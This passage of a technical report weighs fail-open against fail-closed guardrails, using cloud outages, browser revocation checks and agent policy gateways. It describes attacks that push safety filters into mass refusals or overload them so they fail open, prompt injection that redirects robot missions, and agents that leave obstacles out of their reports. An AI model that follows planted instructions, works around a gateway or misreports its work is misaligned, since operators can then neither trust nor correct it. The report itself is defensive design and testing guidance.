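| Approximate quotation of the old code | Usually found the right place | 2.3% |

An exact quotation works as a check on stale information. If the code has changed, the quotation no longer matches, so the edit fails closed and the agent can read the file again. An edit that uses a line number goes ahead even if the code has changed, because a line number contains nothing to compare with the file. Approximate matching is a compromise, but it becomes dangerous when one edit changes several places. Its rate of silent errors rose to 39% in those cases.

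A stricter program that refused small or ambiguous matches made one silent error in 8,320 trials. However, it applied only 51% of the edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching, and the agent has to try again after each refusal.

Althoubi built a checker that tests shell commands before they run. It checks whether the syntax is valid, whether the program exists and whether the program accepts the options. In a test with 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program-name checks caught half of all errors. The options check, which relies on each program's help text, caused all the false alarms.

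That test also fails open when it lacks context. For about 9% of the programs, the checker could not extract any options from the help text, so it let the options through unchecked. Althoubi preferred this to guessing, because an empty list would have made every option look invalid. The code editor, by contrast, refuses in uncertain cases.

Althoubi created the errors artificially, so the figures do not show how often real agents make them. He also tried 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model, and all were valid.

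## When is failing open the better choice?

Althoubi's command checker lets some options through unchecked to avoid false alarms. Google and Cloudflare applied similar reasoning on a much larger scale after outages in 2025. In each outage, a fault in a minor check stopped huge numbers of legitimate requests, and both companies then promised to make more of their checks fail open.

### Blank fields at Google Cloud

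A program called Service Control checks whether requests to Google Cloud are authorized and within the customer's quota, a limit on how much of a service the customer may use. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, Google added new quota checks to this program on 29 May 2025. The new code crashed when it encountered an empty value. Google released it one region at a time, but this didn't reveal the fault because the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release.

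On the morning of 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the new checks within 40 minutes. But in some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. The us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page.

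Parametrix's *GCP Outage June 2025* (2025) reports disruptions at roughly 16% of the more than 7,000 online service providers the monitoring firm tracks. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the knock-on effects lasted until after 6 p.m. Pacific time, more than seven hours after the first crash.

Google had not deliberately made the quota check fail closed. Requests failed because they needed approval from Service Control, which wasn't running. Some copies of Service Control may have blocked requests without crashing. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that Spotify received "unauthorized" errors throughout the outage although its users were still logged in. ThousandEyes infers that some copies kept running but treated the blank fields as "no permissions". Google's report mentions only crashes,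 so this remains ThousandEyes' interpretation.

The case for failing open is strong here because the faulty check concerned quotas. If it had let every request through for 40 minutes, some customers would have exceeded their limits. Google has since promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so it can still serve requests when one check fails.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

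Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) cites the company's estimate that roughly 20% of websites use it. One of its filters, Bot Management, scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program. The filter's machine-learning model needs a file listing its "features", the traits it uses to score requests. Cloudflare sends a new file to its whole network every few minutes.

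On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled Cloudflare's bot-detection feature file with duplicate entries. Cloudflare normally used about 60 features, but the file now had more than 200, which exceeded the software's limit. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that relays traffic, crashed and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had set Cloudflare to block bots also blocked many people.

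Visitors to customers' sites began to see errors at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reported that the failure lasted about 2 hours and 10 minutes, less than Prince's timeline suggests. Engineers lost time because they first suspected an attack. The database was producing good and bad files in turn, so the network kept recovering and failing again.

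The outage of 5 December lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were trying to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites, when they used an emergency switch to turn off an internal test rule. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but the older proxy still looked for the rule's result and returned an error when it found none. The bug had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before.

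In both cases, Cloudflare could have served the websites without the part that failed. A site can show a page to a visitor who has no bot score, and the test rule had no effect on customers' traffic.

Blocking also caused problems beyond the lost traffic. Cloudflare's own security systems kept some of its engineers from the tools they needed for the repair. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for human visitors, which was also down in November. Cloudflare has since set up backup ways to authorize staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees took part in a drill in April 2026.

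Some customers got around the November outage by removing Cloudflare altogether. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several well-known sites did this during a window of about eight hours. Their pages loaded again, but they lost protection against common attacks, including attempts to log in with stolen passwords. A failure in bot scoring had caused the outage, so if Bot Management alone had failed open, these sites could have kept Cloudflare's other filters on.

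### The last good configuration first

In a 2026 post about its completed repairs, Cloudflare says that a system with an unusable new configuration should keep the last one known to be good. If it can't, it should fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than no service. Cloudflare says it has made this choice separately for each failure it reviewed.

Under the new rules, Bot Management would refuse the oversized file and keep using the previous one. If it had no previous file, it would let traffic through. Cloudflare had already said in December 2025 that some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

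Failing stale suits bot detection well. Bots probably change little within a few minutes, so an old file still catches most of them. Cloudflare wrote that, at worst, it would have lost some recent fine-tuning. Staff eventually ended the November outage by manually restoring an earlier file, which the system now does automatically.

Old information can become harmful when conditions change, though. In July 2025, part of Google's network lost contact with the equipment that controlled it. Google's incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), describes this as a "fail open" state. The network carried traffic without any visible problem until its layout changed. Traffic then took poor routes, and some links became so congested that they lost data. An operator who had checked 15 minutes earlier would have correctly concluded that the fallback was working.

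### What blocking protects

All of these outages were accidents. The argument for failing open is weaker when someone may have caused the failure on purpose, as outside clients could with Envoy. The error is then a reason to suspect the request, and a check that fails open would let the attacker through.

Blocking is also usually easier to reverse than letting a request through. If a gateway blocks the sales employee's report because the scan result is missing, the employee can send it an hour later. If the gateway lets the report through and it contains another customer's data, the company can delete the file from the shared folder, but it can't undo the recipient's having read it or force them to return every copy.

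As Saltzer and Schroeder argued, people also notice wrongly refused access sooner than wrongly granted access. Google's engineers were investigating their failure within two minutes, while Okta's login bug remained in place for 99 days. A comparison of the harm from each kind of failure should therefore include the whole time an open failure goes undetected.

These arguments do not require a system to block everything. *AuthGuard-R* is a safety layer for robots that take orders from a language model, and it rejects ordinary missions when facts are missing. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) suggests that the layer can still allow a few pre-authorized emergency actions, such as stopping.

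### How browsers handled unanswered checks

Web browsers provide a long record of what happens when a security check fails open. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser asks for a certificate, issued by an organisation called a certificate authority, that links the bank's name to a cryptographic key. If a thief steals the matching private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires, but the browser has to find out that it has been revoked.

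For years, browsers asked the certificate authority directly whether a certificate had been revoked, often through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). When no answer came, a browser could either reject the certificate ("hard-fail", or failing closed) or accept it ("soft-fail", or failing open).

ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by a Chrome developer, gives good reasons why browsers chose soft-fail. Connections are unreliable, so hard-fail would have caused random errors. Hotel networks often require guests to log in on a secure page before they can reach anything else, including the certificate authority's server, so a hard-fail browser could never have loaded the login page. And an attacker who overwhelmed one authority's server could have taken down every site that used its certificates.

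But soft-fail usually didn't protect visitors from an attacker with a stolen key. To use the key against a visitor, an attacker normally has to intercept the visitor's traffic to the website, and can then usually block the revocation check as well. The browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. An earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it may work 99% of the time, but only when nobody is attacking.

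The checks also delayed pages, since the median successful check took about 300 milliseconds, and they revealed to the authority which sites a person visited. Chrome's developers decided in 2012 to drop most of these checks.

Not everybody agreed that browsers had to accept unanswered checks. GRC's page *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* recommends turning on hard-fail in Firefox, based partly on its author never having had a problem with it. One user's experience is little evidence of how hard-fail would affect hotel guests or what attackers would do if every browser became strict. According to ImperialViolet (2014), GRC also defended soft-fail on the grounds that a browser might download a list of revoked certificates while nobody was interfering and still have it when an attack began. This would help only if the browser had fetched the list after the revocation and the copy was still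 valid.

The 2014 post makes an exception for checks on signed programs. Someone who emails a malicious program to a stranger usually cannot interfere with the stranger's internet connection, so the revocation check is likely to work. That makes the check worthwhile even if the computer accepts the program when no answer arrives. A fail-open check therefore has value only against attackers who cannot make it fail.

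### Revocation in 2026

Browsers have largely replaced live checks of whether a certificate has been revoked with revocation data they already have. Chromium's *CRLSets* states that Chrome generally does not perform online checks. Chrome instead receives a list of selected revoked certificates through its update system. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) estimates that recent versions of this list covered about 1% of all revocations, or 35,000 out of four million.

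Firefox now stores a compressed record of all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs. It updates the record every 12 hours, using about 300 kilobytes of data a day. Mozilla turned this on for desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to stop live checks in Firefox 142 for certificates that verify only control of a domain. The method appeared in Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025) in November of that year.

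Certificate authorities have been moving in the same direction. Their industry forum made OCSP optional in 2023, according to LWN. On 6 August 2025, Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service, which had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason and also mentions the resources the service consumed.

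Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that expire after 160 hours, or a little over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and notes that a stolen key could otherwise remain useful for up to 90 days. The short certificates are optional because not every site can renew them automatically. Let's Encrypt plans to reduce its default lifetime from 90 days to 45 over the next few years.

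| Method | How old the information can be | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Live check that fails open | Typically up to a few days | Block the check during the attack |
| List stored in Firefox | About 12 hours between updates | Keep blocking updates from the time of the revocation |
| Six-day certificate without a revocation check | Up to 160 hours | Use the stolen key before the certificate expires |

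A stored revocation list and a short certificate lifetime both rely on old information, but they work better than the live check because an attacker cannot defeat them with a few seconds of interference. The remaining risk is a delay, which browser makers and certificate authorities can shorten. Chrome's list is much less complete than Firefox's, so a certificate can be revoked for weeks without appearing on Chrome's list.

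### A cost comparison

The following comparison uses invented figures for illustration. Suppose that 1,000 requests reach a guardrail without the context it needs. Let q be the share that the check would rightly have stopped if it had the context. Let H be the average harm from letting one of those through, and B the average cost of blocking a good request. For N requests:

```
cost of failing open   = N × q × H
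cost of failing closed = N × (1 − q) × B

failing open is cheaper when   qH < (1 − q)B
which is the same as           q < B / (H + B)
```

Suppose H is $500 and B is $2. A third option is to use an old decision. Suppose old decisions still stop 90% of the bad requests and wrongly block 1% of the good ones.

| Share of bad requests (q) | Fail open | Fail closed | Fail stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500 | $1,998 | About $70 |
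| 1% | $5,000 | $1,980 | About $520 |

Failing open costs less than failing closed when q is below about 0.4%, or one bad request in 251. Failing stale, which uses old decisions, costs less than either in both rows, which helps explain why Cloudflare tries it first. That result depends on the assumption that old decisions stop 90% of bad requests. If they stopped none, failing stale would cost slightly more than failing open.

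The ratio of H to B matters greatly. For a quota check, H might be only $1. With B still at $2, failing open would be cheaper unless more than two-thirds of the requests were bad. If a bad request instead exposed customer data and cost $50,000, failing open would be cheaper only if fewer than about one request in 25,000 were bad, and few companies could estimate q that precisely.

Averages also hide some of the damage. A thousand blocked requests spread over a year are a nuisance, but a thousand in one minute can stop a business, lock out the engineers who would fix the problem and lead customers to remove the guardrail. B is then much higher than the effect of one blocked request suggests. An average H can also mislead, since most bad requests may do almost no harm while a single one causes a disaster. For actions with that kind of risk, a company may reasonably decide to block even when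 the averages favour failing open.

### When somebody wants the check to fail

The comparison treats q as a fixed number, which is sensible if context goes missing by accident. The timing of a power cut, for example, is unrelated to whether an employee is about to leak a file. But an attacker can choose when context goes missing, so q depends partly on what the guardrail does when that happens.

Suppose the guardrail currently fails closed, and the company finds that q is 0.1%. At that rate, failing open would cost $500, compared with $1,998 for failing closed, so the company changes the setting. Attackers discover that requests without context now get through and add ten bad ones to the usual thousand. The total is now eleven bad requests, which cost $5,500. The company's measurement was correct for the old setting, when attackers had little reason to send requests that would be blocked,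 but it did not apply to the new one.

The comparison should therefore use the share of bad requests expected under each setting. Turner describes how quickly that share can change. An attacker blocked by Cloudflare could see from public address records that a site had removed it, and would then have good reason to try again. Browsers had the same problem with revocation checks. Nearly all unanswered checks were harmless, but an attacker with a revoked certificate could make sure that the browser got no answer.

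Attackers can exploit blocking as well. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied how to make content filters reject harmless messages. In their most effective test on Llama Guard 3, the filter blocked more than 97% of users' requests. The attacker in that test knew the filter's internal parameters and could change the text that an application adds to its users' prompts. These conditions are demanding, although the first is easy to meet if the filter's parameters are public. In another test, the attacker could tamper with a ChatGPT model's training, and the model refused 78% of requests.

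A fail-open setting would not have helped in these tests, because the filter returned an "unsafe" verdict and no information was missing. The operator would have had to notice that the refusal rate had jumped. An attacker can also overload a guardrail so that it returns no verdict in time. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that this can delay other agents that share the guardrail and, if the guardrail fails open, let unsafe actions through.

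Which setting is safer therefore depends on what an attacker would want. Failing open helps an attacker steal customer data, while failing closed helps one disrupt a service such as a hospital's booking system. A company that sends confidential reports should probably worry more about theft, but a public service may have to take both threats seriously.

### Quotas and permissions

Much of the apparent disagreement about failing open comes from treating all checks alike. Google wants to keep serving requests when a quota check fails, but it could still refuse them when it cannot tell whether a user is authorized. Its incident report does not state clearly whether its promise to fail open covers every check in Service Control or only those like the quota check. This matters because failing open on an authorization check during the June outage could have exposed customers' data across much of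 Google Cloud.

Separating quota checks from permission checks has to come first, so that a broken quota check need not affect permissions. As long as one program handles both, a crash affects both, and the operator can only block everything or let everything through.

Limits on quantity can still be important. Quotas can protect a service from overload, which is what happened to a database in us-central1 when many programs restarted at once. For an agent, a limit of ten emails or $200 in payments may be the main safeguard against a repeated mistake. Whether a check should fail open depends more on the damage that can occur while it is off than on what it is called.

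### Actions that can be undone

People who favour failing open are often thinking of reversible actions. If Cloudflare's Bot Management lets an automated visitor read a public page, the harm is usually small and the site can block the visitor later. But the same filter may protect a login page, where a bot could use a stolen password to empty someone's account. Cloudflare can't know how much each customer depends on the bot score, which is a good reason to let customers choose whether the filter fails open.

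A refusal can do lasting harm too. A guardrail that stops an agent from reordering medicine, for example, may cause a shortage. Blocking can also leave ordinary work unfinished, as it did for GPT-4o mini in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The choice for each action therefore depends on whether the company could more easily repair the result of a wrong approval or a wrong refusal.

### Old permissions after a revocation

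Failing stale is harder to justify for permissions than for bot detection. An old feature file becomes slightly less accurate as bots change, but an old permission becomes entirely wrong as soon as an administrator withdraws it.

Cloudflare's November outage shows both the benefit and the risk of failing open. Most people could not log in through Access, the company's service for controlling entry to internal applications, but those who had already logged in could continue. This spared many companies a worse disruption, and nobody got in without having passed the check earlier. But changes to Access settings either failed or spread very slowly during the outage. If a company had tried to remove a dismissed employee's access that way, the employee might have been able to keep working in an open session, though Prince does not report any such case.

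An old refusal is much safer to reuse than an old permission. Reusing a refusal after an employee has gained access causes a delay, while reusing a permission after they have lost access lets them do something the company has specifically tried to prevent. A gateway could therefore keep refusals for hours and permissions for only a few minutes.

Firefox's 12-hour updates and the six-day certificates both allow such a delay, but the right length depends on what someone could do in the meantime. Suppose the upload gateway reuses permissions for up to five minutes when it loses contact with the policy server. An employee who left the account team four minutes ago could still send the report. After five minutes without contact, the gateway has no permissions recent enough to use and must again either block the upload or let it through.

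## How can systems be built and tested so that missing context is noticed?

A gateway that has run out of recent permissions can apply the company's chosen default only if it detects the problem. In many of the failures described so far, the guardrail could not detect that a fact was missing because an earlier program had replaced it with an ordinary value such as an empty list. The first safeguard therefore has to run before any policy does.

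### Check the facts before the policy

*AuthGuard-R*, the safety layer for robots, gives a detailed design for this. In its main example, a hospital employee asks a robot to carry a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. Software turns the request into a structured mission listing the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, the conditions that must hold, and an expiry time. The employee confirms the mission and signs it cryptographically. A language model then plans the trip. One gate compares each action the model proposes with the signed mission, and a second gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot moves only if both gates accept the action.

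The software checks for missing information twice. First, an employee who types "bring the package to the office" cannot sign the mission until the mission identifies exactly one package and one office. Later, the software converts each proposed action into a standard record. If a field is missing, ambiguous, out of range or inconsistent with the robot's state, the software rejects the action or asks for clarification. It must not replace an unknown object with the nearest one.

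Every value also carries a label for its source, and each field accepts values only from certain sources. If the robot's camera captures a notice that Station 101 is closed and deliveries go to Station 103, the model may propose the new destination, but the gate will reject it because only a newly signed mission can change the destination.

An agent that works with documents can get its identity facts in a similar way. Stevens (2026), in *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, describes a company backend that validates the employee's login and sets the user and the task before it calls the agent. The agent should accept calls only from that backend, so the model has no chance to omit or invent the requester. For the report upload, the gateway could then check the remaining facts like this:

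```
for each fact that this action requires:
    if it is absent, empty or unreadable: note "missing"
    if it is older than its time limit:   note "too old"
    if it concerns another file or user:  note "does not match"
```

if there are any notes:
    return "could not evaluate", with the notes
otherwise:
    run the policy
```

Unlike a presence test in Cedar, which protects only the policy that contains it, this check protects every policy that runs afterwards. It needs a separate list of required facts for each action, because a scan result that is essential for an upload may not exist for a calendar search. It also can't detect a missing fact that nobody listed.

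### Record a third result

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for a program that checks agents' actions, shows why "allow" and "deny" are not enough to reveal missing context. A condition that reads a missing field must evaluate to false without causing an error. If no rule matches an action, the engine allows it unless the policy sets a different default. Under the default of allowing, a rule that blocks only files marked "sensitive" would let an unscanned file through, and the log would show an ordinary "allow".

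The draft also requires the engine to deny an action after any unhandled exception and to mark the log entry `error: true`. With the default settings, an exception therefore fails closed and leaves a clear trace, while a missing fact can fail open without one. The rules for outside policy engines, such as Cedar, are less clear. Under one section, the evaluator skips any engine that returns an error and applies the default action if they all do. Another section requires a denial after an error in communicating with an engine. An operator would need to test which rule the software follows.

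Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes a newer policy layer, still in public preview. The program that runs the agent sends this layer a snapshot of the facts at each of eight points, such as just before a tool call. If an error prevents the evaluation, the answer is always "deny". Its developer documentation, *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, reserves reasons that begin with `runtime_error:` for these cases and forbids ordinary policies to use them, so an operator can count failed evaluations separately from real refusals.

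The program that runs the agent has to supply a complete snapshot. Microsoft says a snapshot can include the user's roles, earlier tool calls, approval status, or "anything else the policy may need". If the program leaves out the approval status, the policy may still return a normal verdict, depending on how its author wrote it, so the system still needs to check that required facts are present.

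The log should also keep the result of the evaluation separate from what the gateway did next. GitHub's *Agent Safety*, a set of guidelines for programmers, recommends recording the time, agent, tool, policy name, and "allow" or "deny" decision for every tool call. The following four uploads show what two more fields would add:

| Evaluation | Missing context | What the gateway did |
|---|---|---|
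| Allow | None | Let the upload through |
| Could not evaluate | No scan result | Let the upload through by default |
| Could not evaluate | Approval predates the file | Blocked the upload by default |
| Deny | None | Blocked the upload |

If the log recorded only "allow" or "deny" for each call, the first two uploads would look the same. GitHub also advises programmers to keep users' text out of these logs. A hash of the file would identify it without storing its contents.

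### Set a default for each type of action

Once the gateway detects that it can't evaluate an action, it needs a default. *AuthGuard-R*'s published failure policy has one for ordinary missions and another for emergencies. Ordinary actions fail closed if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, a field is missing, a value comes from the wrong source, the state reading is stale, or the policy checker or mission register produces an error. But a small set of emergency actions can stay available. The robot may stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask for human help.

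A separate policy authorizes these emergency actions in advance under narrow conditions, so they don't need a broken check to let them through. The operator therefore knows everything the robot can do while context is missing, whereas with an ordinary fail-open setting the robot could do anything the model proposed.

Choosing the emergency actions can be difficult. A robot that has lost its position reading may not be able to return to a safe place, which would leave only stopping and asking for help. But if it stops, the nurse doesn't get the medicine. *AuthGuard-R* counts keeping a robot stopped with false warnings as a type of attack.

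A company could set defaults for its sales agent in the same way:

| Action | Default when context is missing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Upload a report to a customer | Block | The company can't undo the customer's having read it |
| Send a payment | Ask a person, and block if nobody answers | Getting money back is slow and uncertain |
| Withdraw a sharing link | Allow and record | The data stays exposed until the link is gone |
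| Search public product pages | Allow and record | A wrong decision does little harm |
| Use a tool that isn't in the catalogue | Block | Nobody has assessed the risk |

The model must not choose which row applies. In *AuthGuard-R*, software assigns each proposed action to a fixed type, so the model can't lower an action's assessed risk by describing it differently.

Some frameworks offer a more general setting. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* documents an `on_error` option with the values "throw", "proceed" and "deny". The default, "throw", presumably passes the error to the surrounding program, whose error handler then determines what happens to the tool call. The fault in gptme's permission check was in such a handler.

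### Check again just before the action takes effect

A fact can pass the first check and become outdated before the upload. For example, a manager might withdraw an approval while the agent is still working. In the scripted tests by Ma and colleagues, a gate that relied on the authorization from the start of a session missed such changes.

*AuthGuard-R* avoids repeating every check by separating facts that can change from those that can't. The gate may verify the signature once and store the result, because the signed mission stays the same. Before every action, it must still check that the mission is current, that the robot's state permits the action, and that the robot hasn't already used a one-time permission.

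The gate's own register of completed and revoked missions can also become outdated. If it reverted to an earlier version after a crash, a finished mission could become valid again without any forgery. *AuthGuard-R* therefore calls for stable storage, a counter that can only go up, or a trusted checkpoint on another machine.

The final check protects only the routes that pass through it. *AuthGuard-R* warns that if the gate crashes, the robot's controller should not carry out the model's raw proposal, and recommends requiring every motor command to pass through the gate. Stevens raises a similar problem with a database tool that can change data. A policy check inside the agent's software can stop a misled model from using the tool, but it doesn't control other code running there, so the company also has to deny the agent access to the tool through cloud permissions.

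Somebody could edit the report between the final check and the upload. The gateway could send the approved file's hash with the upload so that the storage service can reject any file that doesn't match.

### Tell the agent what was missing

*AuthGuard-R* gives a reason code for each refusal, such as `EXPIRED` or `PROVENANCE_DENIED`. If the only problem is a missing approval, it requests one instead of refusing. The upload gateway could likewise reply, "Not uploaded. This version of the file has no scan result. Run the scan and try again." An agent that receives only "access denied" may give up or look for another route. In the ARGUS experiments, guidance on the missing conditions helped some models finish their tasks.

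An attacker can also use detailed refusals to learn which condition to work on next. In *AuthGuard-R*'s live tests, the model under attack did not receive detailed reason codes, so the results don't show whether revealing them is safe. As a precaution, a gateway could tell the agent which step to complete and record exact limits and thresholds only in its own log.

The gateway should also notify the employee, because an agent might not mention the obstacle in its report, as OpenAI found with its GPT-6.2 models.

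### What the AuthGuard-R researchers tested

The researchers built a prototype of about 1,800 lines of code, but they did not test every part of the design:

| Part of the design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Checks on signatures, reuse, robot state, approvals and logs | All 16 unit tests passed |
| Blocking actions that are safe but unauthorized | The gate blocked all 11 hand-built examples and allowed all 7 legitimate actions |
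| Blocking actions proposed by a misled model | In 240 trials, models proposed 109 such actions and the gate blocked them all |
| Emergency actions | Design only |
| Behaviour after the gate crashes | Design only |
| Use with a simulator or standard robot software | Planned |

Each of the 240 trials included planted text meant to change the robot's mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The resulting actions contained wrong facts, such as a different destination, rather than missing facts. They also fell into only five categories, and a gate with fixed rules gives the same answer each time it receives the same action, so the 109 rejections are weaker evidence than 109 independent tests would be.

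One mistake during the trials was closer to a case of missing context. The researchers meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left that condition out of the mission, so the gate accepted a return to base. When they added the condition and replayed the same action, the gate rejected it.

### Test by removing facts

A team can look for such faults in its own test system by removing one required fact at a time and recording whether the action still runs. For the report upload, the tester first sends a complete request and confirms that the file arrives in a test folder. Otherwise, a later refusal might have an unrelated cause. The tester then sends 15 more requests, three for each of the five facts, with that fact deleted, left blank or replaced with an outdated one.

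After each test, the tester looks in the folder as well as the log:

| Did the file arrive? | Log entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No | "Could not evaluate", with the missing fact | The check works |
| No | An ordinary "deny" | The file is safe, but staff may look for the wrong cause |
| Yes | "Could not evaluate" | The check failed open, which is acceptable only if the company chose this |
| Yes | An ordinary "allow" | A quiet failure |

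A second set of tests should start with requests that the gateway must refuse. For instance, the tester sends a file labelled "secret", confirms that the gateway refuses it, then removes the label and sends the file again. If the file now arrives, the gateway fails open when the label is missing. The first set can't reveal this fault because its complete request contains nothing that the policy prohibits.

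A test's result can depend on where the tester removes the information. For example, if a scanner's code turns every error into an empty list of findings, deleting the scan result just before the policy reads it won't expose the problem. The tester has to stop the scanner itself. Disconnecting the scanner, slowing it down and making it return an unreadable response are separate tests, since different code may handle each failure.

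The list of facts should come from what the action needs, not from what the policy mentions. The faulty robot mission didn't refer to the battery reading, so a tester who read only the mission would have had no reason to remove it. If the tester had started from the rule that the robot should return only on a low battery, they would have removed the reading, seen the robot return anyway, and found the missing condition. The same method could expose an AWS trust policy that doesn't check the repository name.

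Most of these tests can use scripted requests, which give repeatable results. Some should also include the model, because it may respond to a refusal by trying another tool. Those tests need many runs. If the forbidden action never happens in 20 independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

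Removal tests don't detect forged facts, and testing one fact at a time can miss a fault that appears only when two systems are down. If the gateway uses stored permissions when the policy server is unreachable, the tester should try that outage with the stored permissions missing too. The team should repeat all the tests after a software update. For example, a gateway that relied on MCP's session ID would have lost it when the July 2026 version removed sessions.

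### Measures that reveal quiet failures

Tests show how a system behaved on the day somebody ran them. To find failures in daily use, an operator can track several measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions without full context | Decisions with a missing or outdated fact, divided by all decisions | Facts that nobody listed as required, and gaps that an earlier program filled with a normal-looking value |
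| Actions without a decision record | Actions in the storage service's log that match no decision, divided by all actions there | Wrong decisions that have a record, and actions that the service doesn't log |
| Refusal rate | Refusals divided by all decisions, compared with the usual rate | One broken rule among many |
| Planted test requests | Share of deliberately forbidden requests that the gateway refuses | Faults that affect only other kinds of request |
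| Age of facts | Time between the creation of each fact and the decision | Facts with no date, or with a wrong one |

Suppose the storage service logs 2,000 uploads in a week, and the gateway has matching "allow" records for 1,988. The other 12 either bypassed the gateway or lost their records, and somebody should investigate each one. If 40 of the 1,988 had no scan result, the gateway allowed about 2% of the recorded uploads without full context. If all 40 occurred within ten minutes, the scanner probably had an outage, while an even spread over the week might mean that one program never sends the result.

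The two logs must come from different systems. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit records every attempted tool call, the policy decision and the outcome, but an upload that bypasses the toolkit would appear only in the storage service's log. Matching the records is easier if every system uses the same identifier for a request. Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* covers ways to connect records from the toolkit's components.

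A tamper-resistant log can still be incomplete. *AuthGuard-R* chains its entries with hashes and stores the latest hash elsewhere, but the hashes don't prove that the gate recorded every event.

If the log stops working, the operator has to decide whether agents may continue without records. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Cybersecurity Control Standards* lists real-time alerts, a shutdown after a failure, and an alternative logging system among its security controls. An alternative log lets agents keep running without losing the records, provided it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main one.

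Many companies probably could not calculate these measures for all their agents. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. 70% let AI make decisions or take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. The commentary on the results comes from a vice-president at Illumio, which probably sponsored the survey. Illumio sells containment software, so it would benefit if companies worried about this gap. But respondents were describing their own organisations, so even 49% may be too high.

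### What the standards require

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, added a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its 2025 list of the top ten risks for web applications. MITRE's CWE catalogue lists the category as *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* explains that a program that detects an error partway through a transaction should fail closed by undoing the whole transaction and starting again. This suits a bank transfer better than a report upload, which is harder to undo. Operators must also decide whether a missing fact counts as an exceptional condition, since it may not cause an error.

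OWASP (2025) published a top ten list of risks for agentic applications in December, including tool misuse and stolen credentials. Its AI security verification standard sets more specific requirements and addresses failing open most clearly. According to *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), the standard's chapter on MCP covers fail-closed behaviour, validating the structure of messages and preventing their reuse. Operators still decide whether to adopt the standard and how to handle tools that don't use MCP.

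OWASP's newer *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which has the same initials as Microsoft's specification, standardises how agent platforms expose the points where a guardrail can intervene and how companies can enforce policies through them. The first public version, 0.1.0, came out on 27 May 2026, according to Fogel's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (2026). Common intervention points make it easier to use one policy on several platforms, but each operator still needs to test what happens when a guardrail doesn't respond.

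SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, instead requires high-impact systems to fail in a known state (control SC-24). NIST's *Fail to Known State* defines this as a state determined in advance. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-24 Fail In Known State*, the control leaves the state, the types of failure and the information to preserve as blanks marked "organization-defined". NIST (2025) updated the catalogue in August of that year, concentrating on software updates and patches.

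SC-24 therefore requires an organisation to choose a default and write it down, but the default doesn't have to be "block". The accompanying guidance mentions availability alongside confidentiality and integrity, so an organisation could argue for either blocking or allowing. It could also leave missing context off its list of failures, in which case SC-24 would not apply when every program is running but the approval hasn't arrived.

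Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may use technical redundancy for this, including backup or "fail-safe" plans. The article doesn't specify whether such a plan should block an action or let it continue, and different trades use "fail-safe" for both.
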